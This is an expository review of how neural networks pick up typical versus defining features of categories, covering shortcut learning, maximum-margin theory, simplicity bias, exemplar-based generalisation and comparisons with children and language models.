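Even when several rules fit the training data equally well, the learner ends up with one of them. Its inductive bias is whatever leads it to that rule rather than the others. In a neural network, this bias can come from how the input represents each feature, the architecture, the initial weights, the loss function or the optimization algorithm.

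Training teaches a classifier to tell apart the classes it is shown, which doesn't require learning what defines each class. If the training set contains only forks and spoons, a classifier can identify every fork by its prongs. But prongs don't define a fork, since a garden rake has them too, and lacking prongs doesn't define a spoon. If small rakes replaced the spoons, the classifier would need a different rule to identify the same forks. What a classifier learns about a category therefore depends partly on the other categories in its training set.

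Most real datasets include a few atypical members of a concept. In principle, one such example is enough to distinguish the defining feature from the typical one, but a classifier may not make use of it.

### A classifier with two features

A logistic classifier is about the simplest neural network. Its single unit classifies an item as a member if the weighted sum of the item's features is positive. The label *y* is 1 for members and −1 for non-members. The defining feature always equals *y*. The typical feature equals *ay* for ordinary items and −*ay* for conflict items, where *a* > 0 is its size in the input relative to the defining feature.

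An example's margin *m* is the classifier's total multiplied by the example's label *y*, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The usual loss is log(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>). Gradient descent reduces this loss by adding each example's features to the weights, multiplied by *y* and by a factor proportional to 1/(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>). This fraction is one half when all the weights are zero and shrinks as the margin grows.

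If the two features always agree, every example's features times its label come to (1, *a*). Every step therefore pushes the weights in the same direction, and they remain proportional to (1, *a*) however long training lasts. An atypical member has the features (1, −*a*), so its total is proportional to

1 × 1 + *a* × (−*a*) = 1 − *a*².

This is negative when *a* exceeds 1, so the classifier rejects the atypical member. It also accepts the look-alike non-member, whose total is proportional to *a*² − 1. With *a* = 0.5, the same procedure and labels produce a classifier that gets both right. Rescaling the numbers that encode the typical feature could therefore turn one classifier into the other without adding any information about the category.

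Now let a share *p* of the training examples be atypical, meaning that the typical feature points the wrong way. These examples contribute (1, −*a*) and the rest contribute (1, *a*), so the first step gives weights proportional to (1, *a*(1 − 2*p*)). An atypical member's total is then proportional to 1 − *a*²(1 − 2*p*), which is positive only if

*p* > ½(1 − 1/*a*²).

With *a* = 2, more than 37.5% of the examples must be atypical for the first step to classify atypical members correctly. With *a* = 3, the threshold is 44.4%. Few datasets come close to these proportions, since atypical members are usually rare.

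*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for larger networks. Early in training, these networks learn a spurious feature faster than the core feature if *β*<sup>s</sup>(2*α* − 1) > *β*<sup>c</sup>, where *β*<sup>s</sup> and *β*<sup>c</sup> are the strengths of the two features and *α* reflects how often the spurious one accompanies the label. The condition for the two-feature classifier has almost the same form: the first step gives the typical feature the larger weight if *a*(1 − 2*p*) > 1. The paper's proof uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as if its internal features stayed fixed during training, so it doesn't cover networks whose features change a lot.

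### What happens if training continues

Every example has equal influence on the first step. Once the ordinary examples have large margins, they contribute little, and the atypical ones, which the classifier still gets wrong, contribute more. With *a* = 2, *p* = 5% and a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier gets worse on atypical members for roughly the first 50 steps, then improves, and gets them right after a little over 200. The weight on the typical feature eventually settles at about 0.74, while the weight on the defining feature keeps growing, so the typical feature matters less and less.

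This fits a general result that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the shortest set of weights, measured as a vector, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If *w<sub>d</sub>* is the weight on the defining feature and *w<sub>t</sub>* the weight on the typical one, the requirements are:

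- *w<sub>d</sub>* + *a* *w<sub>t</sub>* ≥ 1 for ordinary examples
- *w<sub>d</sub>* − *a* *w<sub>t</sub>* ≥ 1 for atypical examples

Adding the two requirements and halving the result gives *w<sub>d</sub>* ≥ 1, so the shortest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0), which ignore the typical feature. The share of atypical examples doesn't matter, as long as there is at least one. Without any atypical examples, only the first requirement remains, and the shortest weights are proportional to (1, *a*), as before.

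So a single penguin in the training set would be enough, given unlimited patience and a world with only two features.

### Why irrelevant detail matters

Photographs contain many details that are irrelevant to the features of interest. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added similar irrelevant detail to a two-feature problem in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their data correspond to the classifier above with *a* = 10 and *p* = 10%, plus 298 columns of random numbers. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the typical feature pointed the wrong way 90% of the time. The classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It scored about 90% on new items whose features agreed and about 30% on those whose features conflicted. Its overall test score was still below chance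 after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The classifier had memorised the atypical training examples by their random numbers. This can require a weight vector with a smaller squared length than using the defining feature does. Relying on the defining feature alone takes a weight of 1, for a squared length of 1. Relying on the typical feature takes a weight of only 1/*a*, because the feature is *a* times as large, but it leaves each atypical example with a margin of −1, which has to rise by 2. With many random columns, each example has a nearly unique pattern, so the classifier can put weight on the patterns of the atypical examples without affecting the others much. For *k* atypical examples and *d* columns, this adds roughly 4*k*/*d* to the squared length. With *a* = 10, *k* = 10 and *d* = 10,000, the total is about 0.014, plus a little to offset the effect on the other examples.

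Puli and colleagues prove a version of this for a large enough training set of *n* examples, of which fewer than a tenth are atypical. With high probability, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the typical feature than on the defining one, provided that *d* is at least a constant times *k* log(3*n*) and *a* is larger than another constant times √(*d*/*k*). This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, when memorising is usually less of a concern. The conditions also show why a handful of atypical examples may not help, since the classifier needs fewer columns to memorise fewer examples.

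The theorem doesn't clearly apply to the experiment. About 100 of the 1,000 examples were atypical, so *k* log(3*n*) is about 800. With 300 dimensions, the first condition holds only if its constant is below about 0.37, and the theorem as stated doesn't give the constant's value. The result may therefore partly reflect how slowly gradient descent unlearns a feature it learned early, rather than the solution it would eventually reach.

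In the same linear problem, Puli and colleagues show that if there are more examples than dimensions, a classifier whose margins are all equal must rely only on the defining feature. To push networks towards this solution, they designed losses that discourage very large margins. On the waterbird pictures, accuracy for the worst-scoring combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs. The networks still made many more mistakes than the linear theorem might suggest.

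Part of the reason may be that members of a class vary. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies linear networks trained on clusters of examples, with large clusters for items that have the shortcut and small ones for items that lack it. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, and every cluster has variance *σ*², then training with squared error gives each cluster's direction a weight of *π*/(*σ*² + *π*), where *π* is the cluster's share of the data. With *σ*² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With *σ*² = 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.98.

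Lim and colleagues also show that the preference for the larger clusters can persist even when the loss controls the margins, so maximising margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. This doesn't contradict the theorem about equal margins, because the defining feature in Puli's data is exactly 1 or −1, whereas every direction in Lim's data varies within a class. The proofs cover only linear networks, but Lim and colleagues report similar patterns in experiments with a two-layer network and with ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier.

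### Availability against predictivity

In the two-feature classifier, *a* stands for how prominent the typical feature is in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The two are easy to confuse in such examples. They generated data from two hidden numbers and chose the probability that each number's sign matched the label. To make one number more available, they multiplied it by a larger factor or made the other harder to recover by passing it through random layers.

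Hermann and colleagues compared how much each network relied on the more available feature with how much the statistically best classifier for the same data relied on it, since even an unreliable feature can help predict the label. Networks with nonlinear units relied on it more than the best classifier did, and when the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one series, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut (the more available feature) 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large. The bias grew as the researchers added layers.

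The theory gives a formula for the trade-off in a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of *μ* times amplification. Here *μ* is the feature's average size before amplification, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time, 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, and 0.25 for one that is right 60% of the time. For the network to be more sensitive to a shortcut than to a core feature that is right 90% of the time, an 85% shortcut needs only about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification, while a 60% shortcut needs about 5.1 times.

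The proof behind these numbers uses the neural tangent kernel, assumes that examples in each class vary little, and replaces the exact formula for ReLU units with a quadratic approximation. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure that Hermann and colleagues use. The theorem therefore shows which feature the network favours, but not whether the preference is large enough to matter. The evidence for that comes from their experiments.

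The same paper proves that linear networks have no such bias, which seems to conflict with both the two-feature classifier and Puli's results. The results probably differ because Hermann's classes overlap. When no linear rule gets every example right, the logistic loss has a single best set of weights. Making a feature ten times as large then makes its best weight a tenth as large, and the classifier's answers stay the same. When the classes can be separated perfectly, no finite set of weights is best, so training selects among many perfect rules, and the scale of the features affects which one it selects. If a classifier can detect a category's defining feature, it can separate the classes perfectly, so the result for linear networks doesn't apply.

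### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be hard to use because it takes more computation. Networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, even when both fit the training data, a tendency called simplicity bias. This matters for defining features because a definition may combine several properties, none of which is very informative on its own.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse an extreme case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither predicts the label on its own. The third number is a simple shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction *λ* of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. A network with four hidden units can compute the true rule exactly.

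A two-layer ReLU network provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. As *d* grows, its accuracy at the end of the analysed training period approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. By then the network has seen enough data to have learned the true rule if the shortcut had been uninformative. Large margins on the ordinary examples slow further learning, much as they do in the two-feature classifier, but here this happens before the network has learned the defining feature.

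The theorem requires *λ* to shrink towards zero as *d* grows, so it covers data in which atypical examples are vanishingly rare. It also describes the network at a particular time, not after unlimited training. For a constant share of atypical examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule while keeping the shortcut. Few everyday definitions are as hard to compute as this rule. A triangle is closed and has three straight sides, which is an "and" condition that a single unit can check once earlier layers have detected the parts. Detecting those parts may be the hard step, and the theorem does not cover it.

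Puli and colleagues point out that simplicity bias cannot fully explain why classifiers prefer typical features. In their problem, both features are equally simple, and the classifier still prefers the typical one. Simplicity bias also mainly describes early training and doesn't explain why the classifier still relies less on a more predictive feature later.

The method used to adjust the weights also affects which feature a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. On an artificial task with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one, a three-layer network trained with plain gradient descent relied heavily on the spurious feature. With Adam, it made more use of the core feature and scored better on the test.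 The data were the same, so the training examples alone can't explain which feature the network used. This result from one artificial task doesn't show that Adam would favour defining features in general.

### Typicality and the order of learning

So far the typical feature has been a single number, but real categories have many typical features that occur together. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives how a network learns such a set. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear units. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, which is the reverse of what a classifier does.

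A small example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals). Singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. The deep network learns a pattern in a time of about (1/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*), where *ε* is a small starting value. A network with a single layer of weights takes about ln(*s*/*ε*). With *ε* = 0.001, the times in arbitrary units are as follows:

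| Pattern | Strength | Deep network | Single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The deep network learns the broad distinctions well before the narrow ones, because more properties vary together along the broad ones. Its prediction for whether a salmon can fly first moves towards 0.25, the average for all four items, and then towards 0.5, the average for the two animals. The prediction falls to the correct value of 0 only when the network learns to separate the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues prove that a single-layer network never makes such temporary mistakes.

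The same mathematics also defines typicality. Each pattern has an axis inside the network, and an item's position on the axis is a weighted sum of its properties. Items further out are more typical, and the network responds more strongly to them. On the axis from plants to animals, moving has twice the weight of flying because both animals move and only one flies. A new animal that moved but neither flew nor swam would therefore be at 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the canary.

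Earlier psychologists had to choose the weights in such sums by hand, whereas here the data determine them. This is a reason to expect typicality effects even in networks not designed to have them. It also means that a property, whether defining or not, gets a large weight if it varies together with many other properties and a small one otherwise.

Saxe and colleagues get exact solutions by assuming very small starting weights, slow learning and nearly uncorrelated inputs. The last assumption fits image classifiers poorly, because photographs of robins and sparrows have much in common. A linear network also can't learn a rule like LaBonte and Muthukumar's, however long it trains.

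### Insides and outsides

Can networks that weigh properties by how they vary together reproduce children's shift from characteristic to defining features? Rogers and McClelland (2000), in *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?*, trained a small nonlinear network on 21 plants and animals. The input specified an item and the kind of question about it, such as what it is, can do or has.

The network made the same sort of temporary mistake as the linear one. Most of the plants had leaves but the pine didn't, and the network still strongly predicted leaves for the pine after being trained 150 times that it had none. It predicted correctly later, once its internal pattern for the pine had moved away from those for the other plants.

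With training, the network also learned to extend different kinds of property to different items. Rogers and McClelland taught it a made-up property of the maple, which was something the maple is, has or can do. After 500 passes through the training data, the network extended all three kinds of property to all the plants. After 2,500 passes, it extended each kind to a different group of items.

Their closest test of internal properties against appearance adapts an experiment by Gelman and Markman on children. The network learned that a brontosaurus was a "dinosaur", had cold blood and weighed a hundred tons, and that a rhinoceros had warm blood and weighed one ton. When it was then given a triceratops with the rhinoceros's visible properties and the name "dinosaur", it predicted cold blood, like the brontosaurus, but a weight of one ton, like the rhinoceros. A general learning procedure with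 no built-in theory of biology can therefore produce a network that generalizes some properties by appearance and others by category.

However, the researchers gave the network the name of the triceratops, so it didn't have to work out the category despite a misleading appearance, which is the harder problem posed by Keil's painted horse. The poster lists the importance of insides among the findings to explain, but none of its simulations makes insides and outsides compete to determine what something is. Their later work deals more directly with how children's concepts change. Rogers and McClelland (2003) simulate conceptual reorganisation in *Semantic Cognition*, and *Précis of semantic cognition* (2008) lists the changes between the ages of 4 and 10 among the phenomena it addresses. They also warn that they kept the model simple for clarity and that it reflects the real mechanism imperfectly.

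*Analogy and conceptual change in childhood* (2008), a commentary on this work, argues that the model fails to simulate children's conceptual change because of how it handles relations. The objection seems particularly serious for a word like "uncle". A two-year-old can be an uncle, but a network cannot discover that he is the brother of somebody's parent by reweighting his size, age or habits. A network could learn to use this relation if someone supplied it as a feature, but the person who prepared the data would then have done the difficult part of identifying it.

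## Training experiments with artificial categories

Researchers can mathematically predict how a very simple network will answer on conflict items after training, but they have to train larger networks to find out. They choose one feature to determine the label and vary how often a second feature, called the distractor, appears with it. They then leave one combination of the two out of the training data and test the network on it. Because they decided what determines the label, they know the right answer for every item.

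### Three training sets and one test item

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) explain their protocol with two invented words. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner sees one of three training sets, none of which contains a green circle, and then has to name a green circle.

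| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds (dax), purple circles (fep) | Could say either | Could say either |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep), purple circles (fep) | Dax | Undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape fit the labels equally well, so the learner's answer shows which it picks up more readily. Dasgupta et al. expect people to go by shape and say "fep". In the zero-shot condition, the training examples include no circles. Both kinds of learner should say "dax", because the green circle shares its colour with the green diamonds and nothing with the purple ones.

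Partial exposure distinguishes rule-based learners from exemplar-based ones. A rule-based learner classifies by the fewest features that separate the classes. Diamonds can now be daxes or feps, but colour still fits every example, so this learner uses colour alone and classifies the green circle as a dax. The green circle is an atypical dax, since every dax in the training set was a diamond. An exemplar-based learner classifies by overall similarity to the training examples. The green circle matches the green diamonds in colour and the purple circles in shape, so similarity does not clearly favour either class.

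The protocol has two measures, both based on accuracy on the withheld combination:

- feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5
- exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias is positive when the learner relies more on the feature that determines the label, and negative when it relies more on the distractor. An exemplar bias of zero indicates a rule-based learner. A learner that classified by colour in the zero-shot condition would already label purple circles correctly, so adding them to the training set should not change its labels. If adding them lowers its accuracy on green circles, it isn't classifying by colour alone.

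How undecided an exemplar-based learner should be depends on how it adds up similarities. The protocol keeps the two labels equally common, so half the partial-exposure examples are green diamonds and a quarter are purple objects of each shape. Suppose that each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by *s*, a number between 0 and 1, and that the learner says "dax" in proportion to the daxes' share of the total similarity. Its accuracy on green circles is then

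0.5*s* / (0.5*s* + 0.25*s* + 0.25*s*²) = 2/(3 + *s*),

which lies between 50% and 67%.

A maximum-margin linear classifier is purely rule-based here. The closest examples with different labels, a green diamond and a purple diamond, differ only in colour, so the widest gap between the classes is along colour. The classifier therefore ignores shape, however prominent it is. When Dasgupta's team tested several learners on points in a plane, a linear classifier showed no exemplar bias, while a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points, showed a large one. Small neural networks showed an intermediate bias, and wider ones were more exemplar-based.

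Even with partial exposure, the training examples don't establish that the green circle is a dax. They also fit the definition "a dax is a green diamond", which excludes it. Only the experimenters know that colour alone determines the label, so the test measures whether the learner also favours the rule with fewer features.

### Film reviews and faces

For a more realistic test, Dasgupta and colleagues used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The label was whether a review was positive or negative. The distractor was whether it contained the word "film", which occurs in roughly half the texts and about equally often in both kinds. They selected reviews to create the three conditions and trained a small network that reads text one word at a time, an LSTM with 20 hidden units. Its accuracy on the withheld reviews was 19.7% in the cue-conflict condition, 84% in the zero-shot condition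 and 30.1% with partial exposure. The two measures are therefore:

- feature-level bias = 0.197 − 0.5 = −0.30
- exemplar bias = 0.84 − 0.301 = 0.54

The network could judge the sentiment of reviews containing a word it had never seen. But after training in which "film" occurred only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, it classified just 30.1% of the withheld reviews correctly. An undecided learner would get at least half of them right, so indecision can't explain this result. The cue-conflict score suggests that the network did badly because it found the word much easier to learn than the sentiment. If partial-exposure accuracy had been 50%, the exemplar bias would have been 0.34, so the reported 0.54 probably includes some feature-level bias.

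The next test used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs labeled for 40 attributes. The researchers chose six pairs of attributes and trained ResNets of 18 sizes. The exemplar bias depended on how hard the two attributes in a pair were to learn, but it was positive even when they were equally hard. Network size did not affect the bias.

Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a real training set can come close to the partial-exposure condition by accident. To imitate this, the researchers withheld all the blond men and trained a small ResNet to tell men from women. The network classified 60.2% of the blond men correctly when the training set included blond women, and 75.1% when it did not. Training on blond women had led the network to treat blond hair as a sign of not being a man, although it could have classified these women without using hair colour. These figures cover only blond men.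 A network that has never seen a blond woman may well do worse on blond women, so discarding data could move the errors from one group to another.

### Equal correlations with different results

One might suspect that exemplar bias is only a new name for sensitivity to correlations, because partial exposure creates a correlation between the distractor and the label and the zero-shot condition does not. The size of this correlation depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the share of non-members that have the distractor and *r* the share of members that have it. If the labels are equally common and *m* is the average of *q* and *r*, the correlation is

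*ρ* = (*q* − *r*) / (2√(*m*(1 − *m*))).

Different values of *q* and *r* can give the same *ρ*. Both of these training sets of 2,000 items have a correlation of 0.58:

| | Partial exposure (*q* = 0.5, *r* = 0) | Comparison set (*q* = 0.825, *r* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members without the distractor | 500 | 175 |
| Non-members with the distractor | 500 | 825 |
| Members without the distractor | 1,000 | 750 |
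| Members with the distractor | 0 | 250 |

With the proportions of the comparison set, the face networks did about as well on members with the distractor as they did in the zero-shot condition. This is probably because the comparison set contains 250 of the items that partial exposure leaves out, as the table shows, so the network is trained on that combination. This result shows that a correlation coefficient can't predict how a network will treat a rare group. It is weaker evidence that partial exposure isolates a separate bias, because the comparison changes both the mixture and whether the test items are new to the network. When the researchers lowered the correlation to the same value in two other ways, the face networks' results did not clearly differ between the two methods.

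### Transformers and language models

The LSTM and the ResNets were small even for 2022, and current language models use transformers. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on small transformers, with two strings of 32 numbers in place of colour and shape. Training can store examples in a transformer's weights, or a user can put them in the prompt, called the context, without changing the weights. The transformers' generalisation was completely rule-based when the examples were in the weights, but when the examples were in the context, they chose the two labels about equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would.

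The result for weights is the opposite of what Dasgupta's group found for film reviews and faces. Either the architecture or the material might explain this. The two strings of numbers were equally easy to use, whereas sentiment is much harder to detect than the word "film". Determining which explanation is right would require training both kinds of network on the same data.

Chan and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, using words for colours and shapes as the features and nonsense words as the labels. They tested only generalisation from context, because testing generalisation from the weights would have required retraining the models on controlled text. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion was less so, and one with 1 billion was almost purely exemplar-based. A small transformer also became rule-based in context after training on sequences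 that required it, so this bias depends on training as well as architecture.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained models don't always generalise by rule from their weights. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which a language model had to turn the made-up adjective "friquish" into a noun. Similarity to known words such as "selfish" explained its choice of "friquishness" better than a grammatical rule did. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) report that models can generalise surprisingly narrowly from further training, and sometimes generalise better when given the same kind of information in context. They tested simple reversals and deductions, not withheld combinations of features, so their results don't directly contradict Chan's.

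In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested how language models handle typical features when circumstances change. Airplanes are typically fast, for example, but one with a broken engine is not. For 199 such pairs of category and feature, they measured the probability a model gave the feature after the plain category ("airplanes are"), after an irrelevant detail ("red airplanes are") and after details that should make the feature more or less likely. Models of every size had trouble adjusting, especially when the detail weakened or contradicted the association. Larger models were not always better. A supporting detail, such as strong engines, raised the probability for 81.9% of the pairs in the smallest model but for only about half in the largest ones.

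These models learned from huge collections of text, so it is hard to tell what caused the pattern. To test this, Mun and colleagues added two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", who are fast, to a collection of simple stories and trained a 68-million-parameter model on it from scratch. Repeating the bare statements about these categories made the model less flexible, while mixing in individual examples, exceptions and explanations for the exceptions made it more flexible. Because the researchers controlled the text, this is causal evidence that atypical members in the training data can make a model more flexible. It does not show that the model learned a definition, because the invented categories had only typical features.

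The answer can also depend on when in training someone tests a model. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used prompts that work like the cue-conflict condition. One prompt lists three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open language model, got 81% of such questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tasks stayed steady throughout.

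Similar swings occurred on statements that sound false but are true. A single training step did not cause such a change, and averaging the weights from five points in training reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving the task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which one the model uses. Whatever the cause, a conflict test on one saved version of a model may give the opposite result from a test on one saved shortly afterwards. The swings on different datasets were only weakly related, so a good result on one kind of conflict item is weak evidence of a good result on another.

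### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Dasgupta's protocol counts a learner as rule-based if it uses few features. This makes sense when a single feature determines the label, but many definitions require several. In those cases, a learner strongly biased toward using few features may learn a typical feature instead of the definition.

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people and networks a category of this kind. Participants learned by trial and error to sort eight bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae, and one of these features, say the wings, gave the right label for six of them (75%). For the other two, a combination of the remaining features reversed the label. One was an atypical member, a good bug with the wings of a bad one, and the other was a look-alike non-member,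 a bad bug with the wings of a good one.

For each of the 207 participants, the researchers trained a network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence of 240 trials. When the exceptions were evenly mixed in, people got 44% of them right in the first 48 trials, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. All 63 networks in this condition also fell below 50%, and their lowest scores averaged 34%. Both people and networks were therefore applying the one-feature rule to bugs it doesn't fit.

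Rubruck's team also varied the order of the trials while keeping the number of times each bug appeared the same. At the end they estimated how many learners were following the rule together with its exceptions:

| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions absent at first, then increasingly common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Exceptions evenly mixed in | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions common at first, then increasingly rare | 19.4% | 29.2% |

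Networks can learn different rules from the same examples if the order changes. Some of this effect was due to recency. After one more block of evenly mixed trials, networks that had started with many exceptions were no longer at a disadvantage. Those that had started without exceptions kept an advantage, though it fell from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points on exceptions.

Rubruck and colleagues think that early training makes learners lose features the simple rule doesn't need, and that a late run of exceptions helps recover them. In a second experiment, with 1,027 people and 1,027 networks, learners first practised either a one-feature rule or a two-feature rule. If the theory is right, starting without exceptions should help more after one-feature practice, because there is more to recover. In the networks, starting this way raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature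 practice and by 1.8 after two-feature practice. People showed the same pattern. The difference disappeared in networks with a frozen hidden layer, which supports the idea that it depends on what that layer had learned.

The close match between people and networks is less surprising because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to fit people's accuracy in the first experiment, and assumed that 30% of the responses were random. The second experiment is stronger evidence, because they kept the learning rate and noise and refitted only the share of random responses.

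Earlier comparisons had mixed results. People learn a category based on one feature faster than one that requires them to combine features, and Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, tested whether neural networks do too. On simple drawings, a network with three hidden layers showed the same difference and a network with one did not. On computer-generated faces, both did. However, the "easy" face categories were two families built around different faces, while each "hard" category mixed the families. Faces in an easy category were more alike, so a learner that relied only on similarity would also find it easier. Larger models don't necessarily have human-like difficulties either. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), the category-learning tasks that were hard for Claude 2, an early language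 model from Anthropic, were not the same ones that were hard for people.

### Children and a network

What counts as an easy feature depends on the learner. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a ResNet-18. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. Learners saw six pairs of objects, of which one, three or all six came with labels. In well-aligned pairs, the objects were easy to compare because irrelevant features didn't get in the way. In poorly aligned pairs, other features varied too, or two members shared a colour that had nothing to do with the category. The figures below are average scores in the conditions with the least and the most labelling:

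| Defining feature | Children, one labelled pair, well aligned | Network, same condition | Children, six labelled pairs, poorly aligned | Network, same condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 48% | 100% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 82% | 93% |

Children learned shape easily and had trouble with size, and the network did the reverse. A study that used only shape would conclude that children are much better at finding the defining feature, and one that used only size would conclude the opposite. (Networks trained on ordinary photographs also often favour texture over shape.)

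The comparison between the children and the network is less even than it appears. When a pair had no label, the experimenter told the child only to look at it, but the network still learned whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The scores may not be comparable either. Qiu and Leong describe the children's score as the number of category members they correctly identified out of six, and the network's as accuracy on all the test images. By that description, a child who accepted every object would score 100%, because errors on look-alike non-members would not count. A learner that relies on typical features should make exactly those errors. Each figure for children also rests on about eight observations, since there were 24 children and 18 combinations of conditions.

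### Same or different

In the experiments above, a learner could do better than chance using a single feature. This is impossible if the category is a relation, such as whether two shapes in a picture are the same. With shapes A and B, the pairs AA and BB are "same" and AB and BA are "different". Knowing that one of the shapes is A doesn't help, and neither does any other feature of one shape alone. The rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem was hard to learn for the same reason.

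*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to train convolutional networks, long the standard image classifiers, to judge whether two shapes are the same. Puebla and Bowers found in 2022 that such networks could do this for shapes like those in their training data but did much worse on other kinds of shape, so they had not learned a general concept of sameness. Large ResNets performed at chance on one set made of lines. More recent work has found better generalisation in large pretrained vision transformers.

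Gupta and his co-authors trained networks with two, four and six convolutional layers on ten kinds of shape, including arrows and irregular polygons. With ordinary training, accuracy on new pictures of the same kinds was close to 50% in nearly every case. These networks mostly found no useful rule, right or wrong, whereas the network in the film reviews found one that worked on the training distribution but gave wrong answers on the withheld group.

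The researchers then used the same pictures and networks but changed the training procedure to meta-learning. This looks for starting weights *θ* from which a network can learn any of several related tasks quickly. For each kind of shape *t*, the procedure takes a step on a few labelled pictures,

*φ<sub>t</sub>* = *θ* − *α*∇*L<sub>t</sub>*(*θ*),

where *L<sub>t</sub>* is the loss on those pictures and *α* is the size of the step. It then measures how well the adjusted weights *φ<sub>t</sub>* classify other pictures with the same kind of shape, and changes *θ* to improve the results across all kinds. Starting weights that suit only polygons do badly on arrows, so the procedure favours whatever the tasks have in common.

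After this training, the six-layer network classified new pictures of all ten kinds of shape almost perfectly. Gupta and colleagues then withheld one kind at a time from training. Accuracy on the withheld kind was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten. It was lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, but above chance even for lines, the hardest.

Convolutional networks can therefore represent the relation, and their earlier failures were due more to how people trained them than to what they can compute. But the withheld shapes may not have been entirely new to the network when it was tested. In meta-learning, a network normally trains on a few labelled examples of a task before its test. If the researchers did this with the withheld shapes, the network had between four and ten labelled pictures to learn from, whereas a person who knows what "same" means needs none.

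### From two features to many

Because the experimenters set the labels, a mistake in these experiments can't come from a careless labeller or from information missing from the input, as it can with a tumour on a scan. It is less clear how much the results reveal about large classifiers of natural categories. Most of the networks trained from scratch were small, and the work on large language models mostly tested what they do with examples in a prompt. To run the partial-exposure test on a large language model's weights, researchers would have to control which combinations occur in its training data, as Mun's group did for a small model, and pay for the training.

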